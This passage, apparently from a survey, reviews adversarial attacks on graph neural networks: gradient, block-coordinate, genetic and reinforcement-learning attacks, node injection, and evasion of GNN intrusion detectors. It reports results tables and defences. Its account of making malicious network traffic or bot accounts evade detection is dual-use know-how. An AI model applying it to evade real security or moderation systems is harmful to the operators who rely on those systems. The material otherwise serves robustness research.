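Projected gradient descent (PGD) can reverse its earlier choices, because it makes no definite flips until the end. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019) adapted this method to graphs. The attack gives every pair of nodes a probability $p_{uv}$ of being flipped. While the attack runs, the model receives a weighted graph in which an absent edge has weight $p_{uv}$ and an existing edge has weight $1-p_{uv}$. The attack loss then varies smoothly with the probabilities, so the attacker can follow its gradient.

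Each round begins with a gradient step, which raises the probability of flips that seem to increase the loss and lowers the others. The new values may add up to more than the budget $\Delta$. A projection then moves them to the nearest values that respect the budget, by subtracting the same amount $\eta$ from every value and clipping the results to between 0 and 1:

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(p + \alpha\nabla_p\,\ell_{\text{attack}} - \eta\right).$$

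Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If the clipped values fit the budget, $\eta$ is zero. Otherwise the attack finds $\eta$ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

For example, suppose the budget is one flip and a gradient step gives three pairs the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their sum, 1.5, exceeds the budget. Subtracting $\eta=0.2$ from each and replacing the negative result with zero gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. A later gradient step can raise the third pair's value above zero again.

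After the last round, the attack draws random graphs by flipping each pair with its probability. In the example, 49% of draws contain only the first flip, 9% contain only the second, and 21% contain neither. The remaining 21% contain both and exceed the budget, so the attack discards them. It keeps the valid graph with the highest loss. Mujkanovic and colleagues drew 100 valid graphs for this final choice.

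The attack can be less effective on the final graph than on the weighted one. During the attack, the model may respond strongly to many edges of weight 0.3, but in the final graph each edge is either present or absent. Geisler and colleagues, who developed a version of PGD for large graphs, recommend monitoring this gap between the two graphs.

### Fitting the search into memory

PGD stores a probability and a gradient for every pair of nodes. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports that an attack of this kind needed around 20 GB of memory on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. On ogbn-arxiv, the adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB if the attack stored every entry.

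Their alternative, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of pairs at a time. It proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $b$ pairs at random and set their flip probabilities to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these pairs only, and project the result onto the budget as in PGD.
3. Keep the promising pairs and replace the rest with new random ones. The attack replaces every pair whose probability is zero, or the lowest half of the block if fewer than half are zero.
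4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds. Then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining probabilities with smaller steps.
5. Sample the final flips, as in PGD.

The extra memory depends on the block size $b$, not on the number of possible pairs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran PR-BCD on Cora-ML with blocks of 500,000 pairs, about an eighth of the total. On ogbn-arxiv, a block of three million pairs covers about 0.02% of the total, so the attack never evaluates most pairs. It can still succeed because many different edges do similar damage and it keeps the useful ones from round to round.

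On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD performed about as well as PGD over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but running more rounds partly made up for small blocks. Attacks computed on a GCN with a budget of 10% of the edges lowered GCN accuracy on Cora-ML from 82.7% to 66.2% with PGD and 64.5% with PR-BCD. GR-BCD, a greedy version of the block method that makes definite flips as it goes, lowered it to 62.2%, so greedy choices are not always weaker in practice, even though they cannot be undone.

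The memory savings allowed tests on much larger graphs. Training a GCN on ogbn-arxiv and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. On ogbn-products, a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly the accuracy of an MLP. Geisler and colleagues also used less than 11 GB of memory to attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers, with a GNN designed for graphs of that size.

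PR-BCD also did better than SGA on single targets when the budget was half the target's degree. It fooled a GCN on 65% of targets on Cora-ML, compared with 51% for SGA, and on 100% of targets on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 90% for SGA. This is probably in part because SGA computes its flips on a simplified surrogate, while PR-BCD used the GCN itself. But PR-BCD also did better on Cora-ML when the victim was the same kind of simplified model, fooling it on 57% of targets compared with 43% for SGA. Geisler and colleagues suggest that SGA misses useful edges because it searches only a subgraph.

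### Limiting the changes at each node

A global budget allows an attack to rewire whole neighbourhoods. When Gosch and colleagues tested PR-BCD under such a budget, it often changed more edges at a node than the node originally had.

LR-BCD is a version of PR-BCD that also limits the number of changes at each node. In most of the original experiments, the limit was half the node's degree, rounded down. The two methods differ only in the projection. Finding the nearest set of probabilities that respects every node's limit is a hard optimisation problem, so LR-BCD uses a greedy approximation. It sorts the node pairs in the block from highest to lowest value and accepts each flip if the global budget and both nodes' limits allow it. If they allow only part of a flip, it accepts that part. Sorting takes most of the time, so the method stays fast.

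As a side effect, the limit prevents LR-BCD from changing any edge of a node with a single neighbour, because half of one rounds down to zero. The attacker therefore cannot target such a node directly or link another target to it. This rules out some of the most damaging edges, since a new neighbour with few links has more weight in a GCN.

How much these limits weaken the attack depends on the budget. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on two graphs in experiments by Gosch and colleagues, where the budget is a share of the target nodes' edges.

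| Graph and attack | No attack | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, PR-BCD | 82.5% | 57.4% | 38.0% |
| Cora-ML, LR-BCD | 82.5% | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Squirrel, PR-BCD | 41.9% | 12.1% | 6.9% |
| Squirrel, LR-BCD | 42.0% | 20.1% | 15.8% |

On Cora-ML, the limits made little difference at a 10% budget, so most of the damage did not require rewiring whole neighbourhoods. At 25%, they preserved about ten percentage points of accuracy because the attack reached the limit at many nodes. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, they made a difference of eight to nine points at both budgets.

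### What the attack tries to maximise

All these methods need a loss to measure whether a change has helped. Many early attacks used cross-entropy, the loss that GNNs minimise in training. For a node with true class $y$, it is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. It rises as the model becomes less confident in the right answer.

A higher cross-entropy does not always bring a node closer to misclassification. Suppose a model with three classes gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. If the model instead gives the true class 0.45 and another class 0.50, the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is 0.80. For attacks on a single node, Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore prefer the negative of the margin in raw scores, the same loss that Nettack uses.

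Global attacks must also divide one budget among many nodes. If the aim is to lower accuracy, any flip used on a node that the model already misclassifies is wasted, and cross-entropy encourages such flips. The table shows how fast different losses rise as a node's margin falls, in the case of two classes. A larger number means that the loss directs the attack more strongly toward that node.

| Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Margin | Tanh-margin | Masked cross-entropy |
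|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (already wrong) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.55 (barely right) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With cross-entropy, the attack gains more than twice as much from pushing the first node further into error as from working on the second, which is easy to flip. The plain margin treats all three nodes alike. The tanh-margin, which Geisler and colleagues proposed, is

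$$\ell_{\tanh} = \tanh\left(\max_{c\neq y} z_c - z_y\right).$$

Here $z_c$ is the model's raw score for class $c$, and $y$ is the true class. The function $\tanh$ is steep near zero and almost flat far from it, so the attack concentrates on nodes close to the decision boundary. Masked cross-entropy, which they also proposed, is ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the nodes that the model still classifies correctly.

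When Geisler and colleagues attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of the edges, the attack with cross-entropy wasted much of its budget on nodes that were already misclassified, while the attack with the tanh-margin concentrated on nodes near the decision boundary. In some of their other runs with cross-entropy, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its original level, even though the loss kept rising.

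On Cora-ML, a greedy gradient attack with a budget of 10% reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.6% with cross-entropy, 69.6% with the plain margin, 65.3% with the tanh-margin and 64.1% with masked cross-entropy. Changing only the loss thus roughly doubled the drop in accuracy. The differences were clearest with small budgets and shrank as budgets grew, since wasting some flips matters less when an attack has many.

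Masked cross-entropy worked best in this greedy attack but hardly improved on cross-entropy in PGD. Once PGD has pushed a node across the boundary, the masked loss no longer rewards the flips that moved it. The projection continues to subtract $\eta$ from those flips' probabilities, so the node returns to its correct class and the attack has to push it across again. The tanh-margin avoids much of this oscillation because it still rises a little beyond the boundary, which pushes the node further past it. Geisler and colleagues therefore used masked cross-entropy for greedy attacks and the tanh-margin for the others.

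### Searching without gradients

The tanh-margin is still a substitute for accuracy, which has no useful gradient because it changes only when a prediction flips. EvA, an attack by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, uses accuracy directly. It is a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps many candidate solutions and repeatedly combines the best ones.

Each candidate is a list of pairs to flip, as long as the budget allows. EvA starts with 1,024 random lists. In each of 500 rounds, it applies every list to the graph, runs the model and measures the accuracy on the nodes under attack. It then creates the next set of lists as follows:

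- It keeps the lists that lower accuracy the most.
- To choose a parent for a new list, it draws two lists at random and takes the better one.
- It cuts two parents at up to 30 random points and joins alternating pieces into a new list.
- It replaces each pair in the new list with another pair with a probability of 1%.

Dai and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm in 2018, but gradient attacks soon overtook it. EvA differs from that algorithm mainly in two ways. It measures success by accuracy instead of a loss similar to cross-entropy. It also requires every random replacement edge to have one end at a node that is under attack and still correctly classified, whereas the older method drew replacements from the whole graph.

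The choice of measure mattered most. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, the basic search left a GCN at 76.9% accuracy. Choosing better replacements lowered this to 68.8%, using accuracy instead of cross-entropy as the measure lowered it to 48.3%, and making both changes lowered it to 42.0%. Cross-entropy is therefore a poor measure even for a search that uses no gradients.

The next table compares EvA with the block methods on the same task, where clean accuracy is 81.1%. The setting is inductive, and the budget is a share of the edges that touch the test nodes. In the last two rows, each node's degree can grow by at most half its original value.

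| Attack on a GCN, Cora-ML | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 76.4% | 66.5% | 58.5% |
| EvA | 74.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| LR-BCD | 78.5% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| EvA with limits per node | 75.1% | 60.2% | 56.1% |

EvA's advantage over PR-BCD grew from less than two percentage points at 1% to more than 16 at 10%. Even with limits on the changes at each node, EvA reduced accuracy more than PR-BCD did without them. The GCN was therefore considerably less robust than its accuracy under PR-BCD suggested.

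EvA also worked against other models. At a 15% budget, it cut the accuracy of GAT, which learns its neighbour weights, to 9.4%, compared with 39.9% under PR-BCD. APPNP, the most robust GNN in the earlier Nettack comparison, fell to 44.8%, not far above the GCN's 37.7%. The two comparisons used different graphs and budgets, but they suggest that much of APPNP's apparent robustness came from testing it with an attack designed for another model.

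The size of EvA's advantage depends on the experiment. On a graph of computer products sold on Amazon, EvA lowered accuracy to 60.1% at a 10% budget, and PR-BCD lowered it to 62.0%. At a 15% budget on Cora-ML, EvA led PR-BCD by 15 percentage points in the inductive setting. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues repeated the experiment in the transductive setting, the attacks they compared came within about two points of one another.

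EvA has to be adapted for large graphs because random lists rarely contain useful flips. On ogbn-arxiv, Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the test nodes into 98 groups of about 500. They attacked the groups one after another, giving each a share of the budget and keeping all earlier flips in place. Accuracy before the attack was 70.5%.

| EvA on ogbn-arxiv | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
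| All test nodes at once | 66.9% | 65.2% | 63.5% |
| One group at a time | 61.1% | 51.6% | 47.6% |

Without this divide-and-conquer approach, PR-BCD was slightly ahead of EvA at a 1% budget, with 66.3%. Dividing the nodes into groups also made PR-BCD much stronger, though still weaker than EvA. Part of the improvement on ogbn-arxiv therefore comes from breaking up the task, not from the genetic search.

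Accuracy is a useless guide for attacks on a single node because it is either 0 or 1, so a list of edge flips that almost changes the prediction scores the same as one that has no effect. EvA therefore uses the tanh-margin for these attacks. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD did better with a budget of one flip, and EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten flips, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. This pattern is consistent with interactions between flips, which matter only when there are at least two. With a budget of one, an attacker with access to the model can find the best flip by brute force and needs neither method.

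EvA has to run the model many times to get its results. An attack with 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds evaluates 512,000 edited graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, EvA used 45 candidates and 300 rounds for each of the 98 groups, which is about 1.3 million evaluations in total. PR-BCD took 600 gradient steps on Cora-ML, each with one forward and one backward pass.

The difference in running time is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because EvA can combine many edited graphs into one large graph with separate parts and process them in a single pass. On PubMed, the two attacks achieved similar results when each had less than a minute to run. With more time or memory, EvA kept improving, but PR-BCD barely improved, even with larger blocks and more steps.

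This makes EvA practical for developers who want to test their own model. An outside attacker would have to submit hundreds of thousands of edited graphs to the target system, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge can be unrealistic. But EvA needs only the model's outputs, so it can optimize for goals that have no gradient, such as reducing the number of predictions that a robustness certificate covers.

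## What can an attacker do with only a partial view of the graph and no view of the model?

An attacker outside the organisation that runs a model usually cannot compute gradients on it, and may not see the whole graph either. This section first covers attackers who see the graph and can query the model, then those who control only one node, those who have no labels and make no queries, and finally those who see only the edges of their targets.

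### Learning from the model's answers

Dai and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees the whole graph, can flip a few edges near the target, and can ask the model to classify the edited graph. In the hardest version, the model returns only a class. This answer has no gradient, and it doesn't show whether a failed attempt came close. Their attack, RL-S2V, therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error:

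1. The program starts with the clean graph and a target node.
2. It picks one node, then a second, and flips the edge between them.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has used its budget.
4. It queries the model and receives a reward of +1 if the target's class is wrong and −1 if it is right.

The program learns to estimate the final reward each choice will lead to and always takes the choice with the highest estimate. It picks the two ends of an edge separately, so on Cora it scores about 5,400 options for each flip instead of 3.7 million pairs. If the attacker can also see the model's confidence, they can use the model's loss as the reward, which rewards partial progress.

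Dai and colleagues trained a single attack program on many targets. The program is itself a GNN that evaluates nodes by their features and neighbourhoods, so it can work on targets that were not in its training data. An attacker can train it on nodes they are allowed to query, then apply it to others without further queries.

Later tests found RL-S2V weak and slow. In *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.6% to about 79% with one flip per target and 75% with five. On PubMed, the attack did not finish within ten hours with a budget of more than one flip.

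*Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring*, which Ma and Wang (2021) later published as *Graph Adversarial Attack via Rewiring*, presents ReWatt, an attack that also uses reinforcement learning and requires only the model's predicted classes. ReWatt targets models that classify whole graphs instead of single nodes. Each swap deletes the edge between one node and a second, then links the first to a third node that was two steps away from it. In a social network, this means dropping a friend and befriending a friend of a friend. ReWatt queries the model after every swap and receives a reward of 1 when the predicted class changes and a small penalty when it doesn't.

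This kind of swap is meant to disturb the graph less than separate additions and deletions. It leaves the number of edges unchanged, and it also has little effect on the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, $L = D - A$, where $D$ contains the node degrees. Several measures of a graph's overall shape depend on these eigenvalues, including its algebraic connectivity, which reflects how hard the graph is to split in two. An eigenvector $x$ assigns a number to every node, and a swap changes the corresponding eigenvalue by approximately

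$$\Delta\lambda \approx (x_1 - x_3)^2 - (x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

where the subscripts refer to the first, second and third nodes. The first term comes from the added edge and the second from the deleted one, so they partly cancel. For the smallest eigenvalues, the numbers also vary slowly across the graph, which makes both terms small when the three nodes are close together.

Suppose the three nodes have the values 0.10, 0.12 and 0.13, and a distant node has the value −0.20. Replacing the first node's edge to the second with an edge to the third changes the eigenvalue by 0.0005, while linking the first node to the distant one changes it by 0.09. Linking the first node to the third without deleting anything changes it by only 0.0009. In this example, the change is small mainly because the new neighbour is nearby, not because the addition is paired with a deletion.

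*Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* reports that ReWatt outperformed RL-S2V, and that ReWatt's developers attributed this to a better balance of additions and deletions and to the design of its rewards. ReWatt's restriction to nearby nodes would probably be a greater handicap in attacks on single nodes, because on a homophilous graph, nodes two steps away often share the target's class, and linking to them does little harm.

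### Attacking through another node

An attacker may also have no control over the target node. Nettack's influencer attacks work through five of the target's neighbours. The attacker sees the graph, the features and the training labels, but makes no queries to the model. These attacks cut the share of correctly classified targets from 90% to 67% on Cora and from 88% to 62% on Citeseer.

In *Single-Node Attacks for Fooling Graph Neural Networks*, Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker just one node, drawn at random from those close enough to affect the target. The attacker can change that node's features, or add or remove one of its edges. For an edge change, the attacker considers the node's existing edges and possible new ones to nodes within one step of the target, then picks the one with the most harmful gradient.

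The attack needs gradients, which an outsider does not have. Finkelshtein and colleagues argue that an outsider could query the model, train an imitation on its outputs, and compute the gradients from the imitation. But their equations use the attacked model itself, so the results are best read as what an attacker with a very good imitation could achieve.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy after these attacks. Twitter is a graph of users whom the model classifies as hateful or not.

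| What the attacker changes | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 89.1% |
| Features of a random node | 71.5% | 47.7% | 74.3% | 85.5% |
| Features of a random node that is not a neighbour | 76.5% | 61.2% | 75.5% | 87.8% |
| Features of the target's least-connected neighbour | 61.2% | 34.5% | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| One edge of a random node | 70.5% | 48.2% | 59.7% | 82.7% |
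| One edge anywhere in the graph | 29.7% | 11.9% | 15.3% | 82.0% |

On Cora, the attacker changes at most 14 of the 1,433 words. These changes do much more damage when the attacker chooses the neighbour with the fewest links, which has the most weight in a GCN. The attacker can make this choice without knowing anything about the model.

Single-edge attacks did little harm on Twitter, where the average node has about 46 neighbours, compared with four on Cora. This fits the earlier finding that the classification of well-connected nodes is harder to change. Changing a random node's features did even less harm on Twitter, but changing the features of the target's least-connected neighbour lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points.

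Forcing a particular wrong class is harder. Changing a single edge of a random node did this for 8% of targets on Cora, and changing the best edge anywhere in the graph did it for 59%.

On Citeseer, Nettack's influencer attack lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points, from 88% to 62%, while the single-edge attack by Finkelshtein and colleagues lowered it by 20 points, to 48.2%. Finkelshtein and colleagues conclude that their attack is more effective than earlier ones on this dataset, but accuracy was already lower at the start of their experiment. Nettack also controlled more nodes, and the GCN was retrained after its changes.

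The damage also depends on the model. Choosing the best edge by gradient reduced GraphSAGE's accuracy on Cora from 78.7% to 48.9%, but GAT's only from 78.2% to 67.8%. GAT may look more robust only because gradients are a poor guide to its weak points. Akhondzadeh and colleagues' search without gradients damaged it far more than a gradient attack did.

### Attacking without labels or queries

Sharma and colleagues' attack, GRAND, needs no labels and makes no queries to the model. The attacker sees the graph and the node features, but doesn't know the model or even its task, which might be to classify nodes or to predict missing edges. The attacker controls a set of nodes, such as colluding bots, and can change edges only among those nodes and the target.

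GRAND relies on the fact that a GNN's output for a node depends on its neighbourhood, whatever the task. It tries to replace as much of that neighbourhood as possible. If $N$ is the target's $k$-hop neighbourhood before the attack and $N'$ the one after it, the distortion is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{|N\cap N'|}{|N\cup N'|}.$$

Suppose the target has ten nodes within two steps. Adding an edge that brings in 15 new nodes gives a distortion of $1-10/25 = 0.6$. Deleting an edge that cuts off four of the original ten gives $1-6/10=0.4$. Making both changes gives $1-6/25=0.76$.

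Sharma and colleagues prove that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The attacker has to choose a few nodes whose neighbourhoods, which can overlap, together cover as many new nodes as possible. GRAND therefore trains a program by reinforcement learning, as RL-S2V does. The program's reward after each flip is the estimated added distortion, which the attacker can compute from the graph alone.

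On Cora, GRAND lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.6% to about 66% with one flip per target and 47% with five. It was much less effective against GraphSAGE, whose accuracy fell from 80.8% to about 79% with one flip and 69% with five. GF-Attack, an older method, did slightly better than GRAND against GraphSAGE with both one flip and five. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* describes GF-Attack as working from node features and a mathematical model of how information spreads over the graph.

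GRAND's measure counts how many nodes change but ignores their classes, so an attacker could replace a whole neighbourhood with nodes of the same class and cause high distortion that might not change the prediction. In practice, Sharma and colleagues found that edges to nodes with dissimilar features tended to cause more distortion, but the correlation was weak (−0.20).

*Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) also hides the features from the attacker, who sees only which nodes are linked but can add an edge between any two of them. To add $k$ edges, Structack selects the $2k$ least central nodes, for example those with the lowest degrees, and pairs them so that the two nodes in each pair are as far apart or as dissimilar in their connections as possible. Choosing nodes with few links again exploits their greater weight. Distant nodes are more likely to belong to different communities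 and hence to different classes.

The next table compares one version of Structack with random edge additions and with PGD, which in this experiment had access to the model's parameters, the features and some of the labels. The budget was 5% of the edges.

| GCN accuracy after | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.4% | 71.9% | 94.7% |
| Random additions | 80.6% | 72.6% | 83.6% |
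| Structack | 78.4% | 71.7% | 76.0% |
| PGD | 75.2% | 63.8% | 83.3% |

Structack had almost no effect on Citeseer but did more damage than PGD on PolBlogs, probably because the communities of political blogs match the two classes closely. Hussain and colleagues trained the GCN on the edited graph, so these are poisoning results and do not show how well the same edges would work against an already trained model.

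Structack is fast but easier to detect than PGD. On PubMed, its quickest version took less than two minutes, compared with about 26 hours for PGD, which needed too much memory to run on a graphics card. Hussain and colleagues also tested whether an attack significantly changed the distribution of node degrees or of clustering, which measures how often a node's neighbours are linked to one another. On Cora, PGD could change 7.5% of the edges before the test detected it, while Structack could add no more than 1%, so the test would have detected Structack at the 5% budget used in the table.

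### Seeing only each target's own edges

Blackknife, the rewiring attack by Gao and colleagues, works with a much narrower view. It attacks GNNs for graphs with several types of nodes and edges. Each type of edge is called a relation. In a film database, for example, one relation links films to actors and another links films to directors.

As noted earlier, the attacker never queries the model. For each target, they see only its own edges, its true class, and the features of the target, its neighbours and a list of possible new neighbours. In the experiments, this list contained the 5% of nodes of each type whose features were most similar to those of the target's existing neighbours. The attacker does not see what else these nodes are connected to. The attack proceeds as follows:

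1. Combine the visible edges of all targets into one small graph. In the experiments, the targets were a random 10% of the nodes of the type being classified.
2. Train a surrogate on this graph, using the targets' true classes. The surrogate has separate weights for each relation.
3. Assign every possible deletion and addition a value between 0 and 1, as in PGD, and adjust the values to lower the surrogate's margin for the true class. A projection keeps them within the budget and balances deletions and additions within each relation.
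4. While adjusting the values, penalise new neighbours that resemble the target less than the old ones did. Also favour changes that a detector, which Blackknife trains alongside the attack, mistakes for normal connections.
5. Select the deletions with the highest values and pair each with an addition in the same relation.

A swap can replace one of a film's actors with another actor, but never with a director. The film keeps the same number of each, but its new neighbours as a group can still be very different from the old ones. If a film has three actors and one director, swapping all three actors replaces three quarters of its edges.

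The surrogate can work because a node's immediate surroundings often reveal its class. Gao and colleagues trained a separate model that used only direct neighbours, and it reached 92% accuracy on the paper network ACM, 79% on the author network DBLP and 56% on the film database IMDB.

The table shows Blackknife's success rates with up to three swaps per target. The rates cover only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack. Each column is for one of five GNNs designed for this kind of graph.

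| Dataset | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN | RE-GNN | SeHGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 76.3% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 74.2% | 75.5% |
| DBLP | 72.5% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 72.8% |
| IMDB | 60.2% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 53.8% | 69.5% |

With one swap, success rates ranged from 24% to 39% on ACM, from 38% to 58% on DBLP and from 42% to 50% on IMDB. Part of this success does not depend on choosing the swaps carefully, since random swaps against HGT with the same budget of three made it misclassify about 32% of targets on ACM, 41% on DBLP and 39% on IMDB.

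Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons with three other attacks, including RL-S2V. The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because some of the other attacks gave odd results. RL-S2V fooled HAN on 29% of DBLP targets when allowed two flips but on only 11% when allowed four. A well-tuned attack should not get worse when allowed more flips, since it can leave the extra ones unused.

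Gao and colleagues also tested three defences against attacks of up to three swaps: a filter that removes new edges between nodes with unusually dissimilar features, a detector (a classifier trained separately to detect altered neighbourhoods), and RoHe, a GNN designed to resist attacks.

| Dataset | HGT, undefended | HGT with filter | HGT with detector | RoHe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 84.3% | 83.3% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
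| DBLP | 69.0% | 68.2% | 51.0% | 61.3% |
| IMDB | 63.0% | 54.2% | 44.8% | 66.2% |

The filter made almost no difference on ACM and DBLP, which is unsurprising because Blackknife already favours similar neighbours. The detector reduced success rates by 18 to 20 percentage points on all three datasets. Gao and colleagues did not test defences that clean the graph using information from beyond the target's neighbourhood, and they name such defences as a limitation.

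The assumption that the attacker knows the true classes is sometimes realistic, since someone who runs bots knows that they are bots. But the surrogate needs many labelled targets, and an attacker who wants to hide a single account would not have them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the attack needs a batch of targets and say future work should reduce this number.

### What a real system lets an attacker change

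Blackknife also assumes that the attacker can delete a target's edges. Computer networks show why this may be impossible. Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied GNNs that look for malicious traffic. The nodes are network endpoints, each a combination of an address and a port, and the edges are records of communication between them. The attacker has taken over at least one machine and knows some of the others, but has no access to the detector or to the system that builds the graph. This leads to several restrictions:

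- The attacker can add edges by creating new traffic, but cannot delete edges, because that would require access to the protected system that records them. Rewiring is therefore impossible too.
- New traffic must look plausible to someone who inspects it.
- The original malicious traffic must still do its job. Adding edges meets this condition automatically, because it leaves that traffic unchanged.
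- Common protections against forged addresses largely prevent the attacker from adding edges that appear to come from machines they do not control.

The attacks were effective even with these restrictions. Before the attacks, the two detectors Venturi and colleagues tested found between 92% and 98% of malicious traffic on average, depending on the dataset. The researchers then added harmless connections from each compromised endpoint to random destinations, without querying the detector or training a surrogate. On botnet data, one added connection per endpoint let most malicious traffic evade the first detector, E-GraphSAGE. The second, which represents each communication record as a node instead of an edge, was harder to evade, but in most cases its detection rate fell below 50% with more than five added connections per endpoint.

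Adding one connection per compromised endpoint creates many new edges in the botnet data, which contain many such endpoints. In the largest case, it adds 13,755 edges, about 3% of the total. Data from a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system with traffic, contained only 202 compromised endpoints. For each connection added per endpoint, the new edges amounted to about 0.2% of the total, and they had no clear effect.

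The type of change also matters. Adding connections to new endpoints, a form of node injection, did little harm to E-GraphSAGE unless the attacker added very many. When the attacker added malicious traffic, detection rates sometimes rose again once there was enough of it to form a recognisable pattern. Changing the features of the malicious traffic, such as its duration or size, hardly affected either GNN, although the same changes reduced a conventional classifier's average detection rate on the botnet data to about 10%.

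Bahi (2026) objects more broadly, in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, that real attackers may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges, even though many attacks rely on this ability. He considers robustness a central concern in fields with active adversaries, such as fraud detection and security, and a more theoretical one elsewhere. Hussain and colleagues likewise concede that real attackers may not be able to link arbitrary pairs of nodes.

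The intrusion experiments partly address this objection, since they used only changes an attacker could plausibly make. But they do not justify applying success rates from unrestricted attacks to real systems. In experiments by Finkelshtein and colleagues, an attacker who could use the best single edge anywhere in the graph lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 51 percentage points, while an attacker limited to one edge of a random node lowered it by 10.

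## What happens when the new neighbours are unlike any in the training data?

An attacker who only flips edges has to work with the nodes already in the graph. An attacker who can add nodes also decides what those nodes look like, and can give a target neighbours that resemble nothing the model saw in training. The usual term for such neighbours is "out-of-distribution", and it covers three situations:

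- Real nodes in unusual combinations. Each neighbour is ordinary, but nodes like the target rarely have links to it, or to so many others like it.
- Injected nodes with ordinary features, such as a fake account that copies a real user's profile.
- Injected nodes whose features the attacker has optimised to do the most damage. These can be far from any real node.

Flipping edges creates no new nodes, so only the combination of neighbours can be unusual. *EDoG* includes a detector for this case, which uses measures of the mix of classes around each node, including the number of classes among its neighbours and how often the two most common ones appear. Most true classes are unknown, so the detector uses a GNN's predictions instead.

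The detector is meant mainly for targets with many links. If an attacker adds eleven neighbours from another topic to a paper whose twelve neighbours all share its own, the count for the second most common class rises from 0 to 11. A paper with one neighbour may need only one or two new links, so it can be hard to tell apart from the many untouched papers that have two or three neighbours from different topics.

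### Why free choice of features makes a neighbour stronger

Injection enlarges both matrices that the model receives. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, write the new graph as

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_{\text{atk}} \\ A_{\text{atk}}^\top & O_{\text{atk}} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{atk}} \end{bmatrix}.$$

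The original graph $A$ stays intact. $A_{\text{atk}}$ contains the links between original and injected nodes, $O_{\text{atk}}$ contains the links among injected nodes, and $X_{\text{atk}}$ contains the injected nodes' features. A GNN applies the same weights to every node, so it can run on the larger graph without retraining.

The attacker may add at most $\Delta$ nodes with at most $b$ edges each. Every feature must lie between the smallest and largest values in $X$. This limit is loose because it applies to each feature separately, so an injected node can have the largest value in hundreds of features at once, even if no real node does.

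The two-layer GCN without the ReLU shows what the attacker gains. If $v$ is the target and $w$ a new neighbour, the neighbour's own features raise the score of a wrong class $c$ relative to the true class $y$ by

$$[\hat A'^2]_{vw}\; x_w \cdot (W_c - W_y),$$

where $W_c$ and $W_y$ are the columns of weights for the two classes. An attacker who flips edges must take $x_w$ from an existing node. An attacker who injects a node can set each feature to its maximum where $W_c - W_y$ is positive and to its minimum where it is negative.

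Suppose each node has four features between −1 and 1, and $W_c - W_y$ is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.4). A real node with features (0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.3) contributes 0.36 before multiplying by the factor for its position. An injected node with features (1, −1, 1, −1) contributes 1.4, almost four times as much. It resembles the neighbour in the earlier averaging example that scored −3 and outweighed all the others.

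The attacker can also give an injected node few links, so that it has a large weight in a GCN.

### TDGIA: edges first, then features

*TDGIA* (Zou et al., 2021) first analyses where a graph's structure leaves a GNN vulnerable to injection. In a GCN, these weak points include nodes with few links. The attack chooses the new nodes' edges with a rule based on these weak points, using information about each node's immediate neighbourhood. It then optimises the new nodes' features on a surrogate model.

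Choosing the edges first simplifies the search, because the attacker can then find the features by ordinary continuous optimisation. But the best edges may depend on which features the attacker can create.

### The argument that injection gives itself away

Chen and colleagues prove that, without a defence, injecting nodes on an equal or smaller budget can do at least as much harm as modifying edges. The proof assumes a fixed linear GNN, a graph without isolated nodes, small budgets and attackers who always find the best changes.

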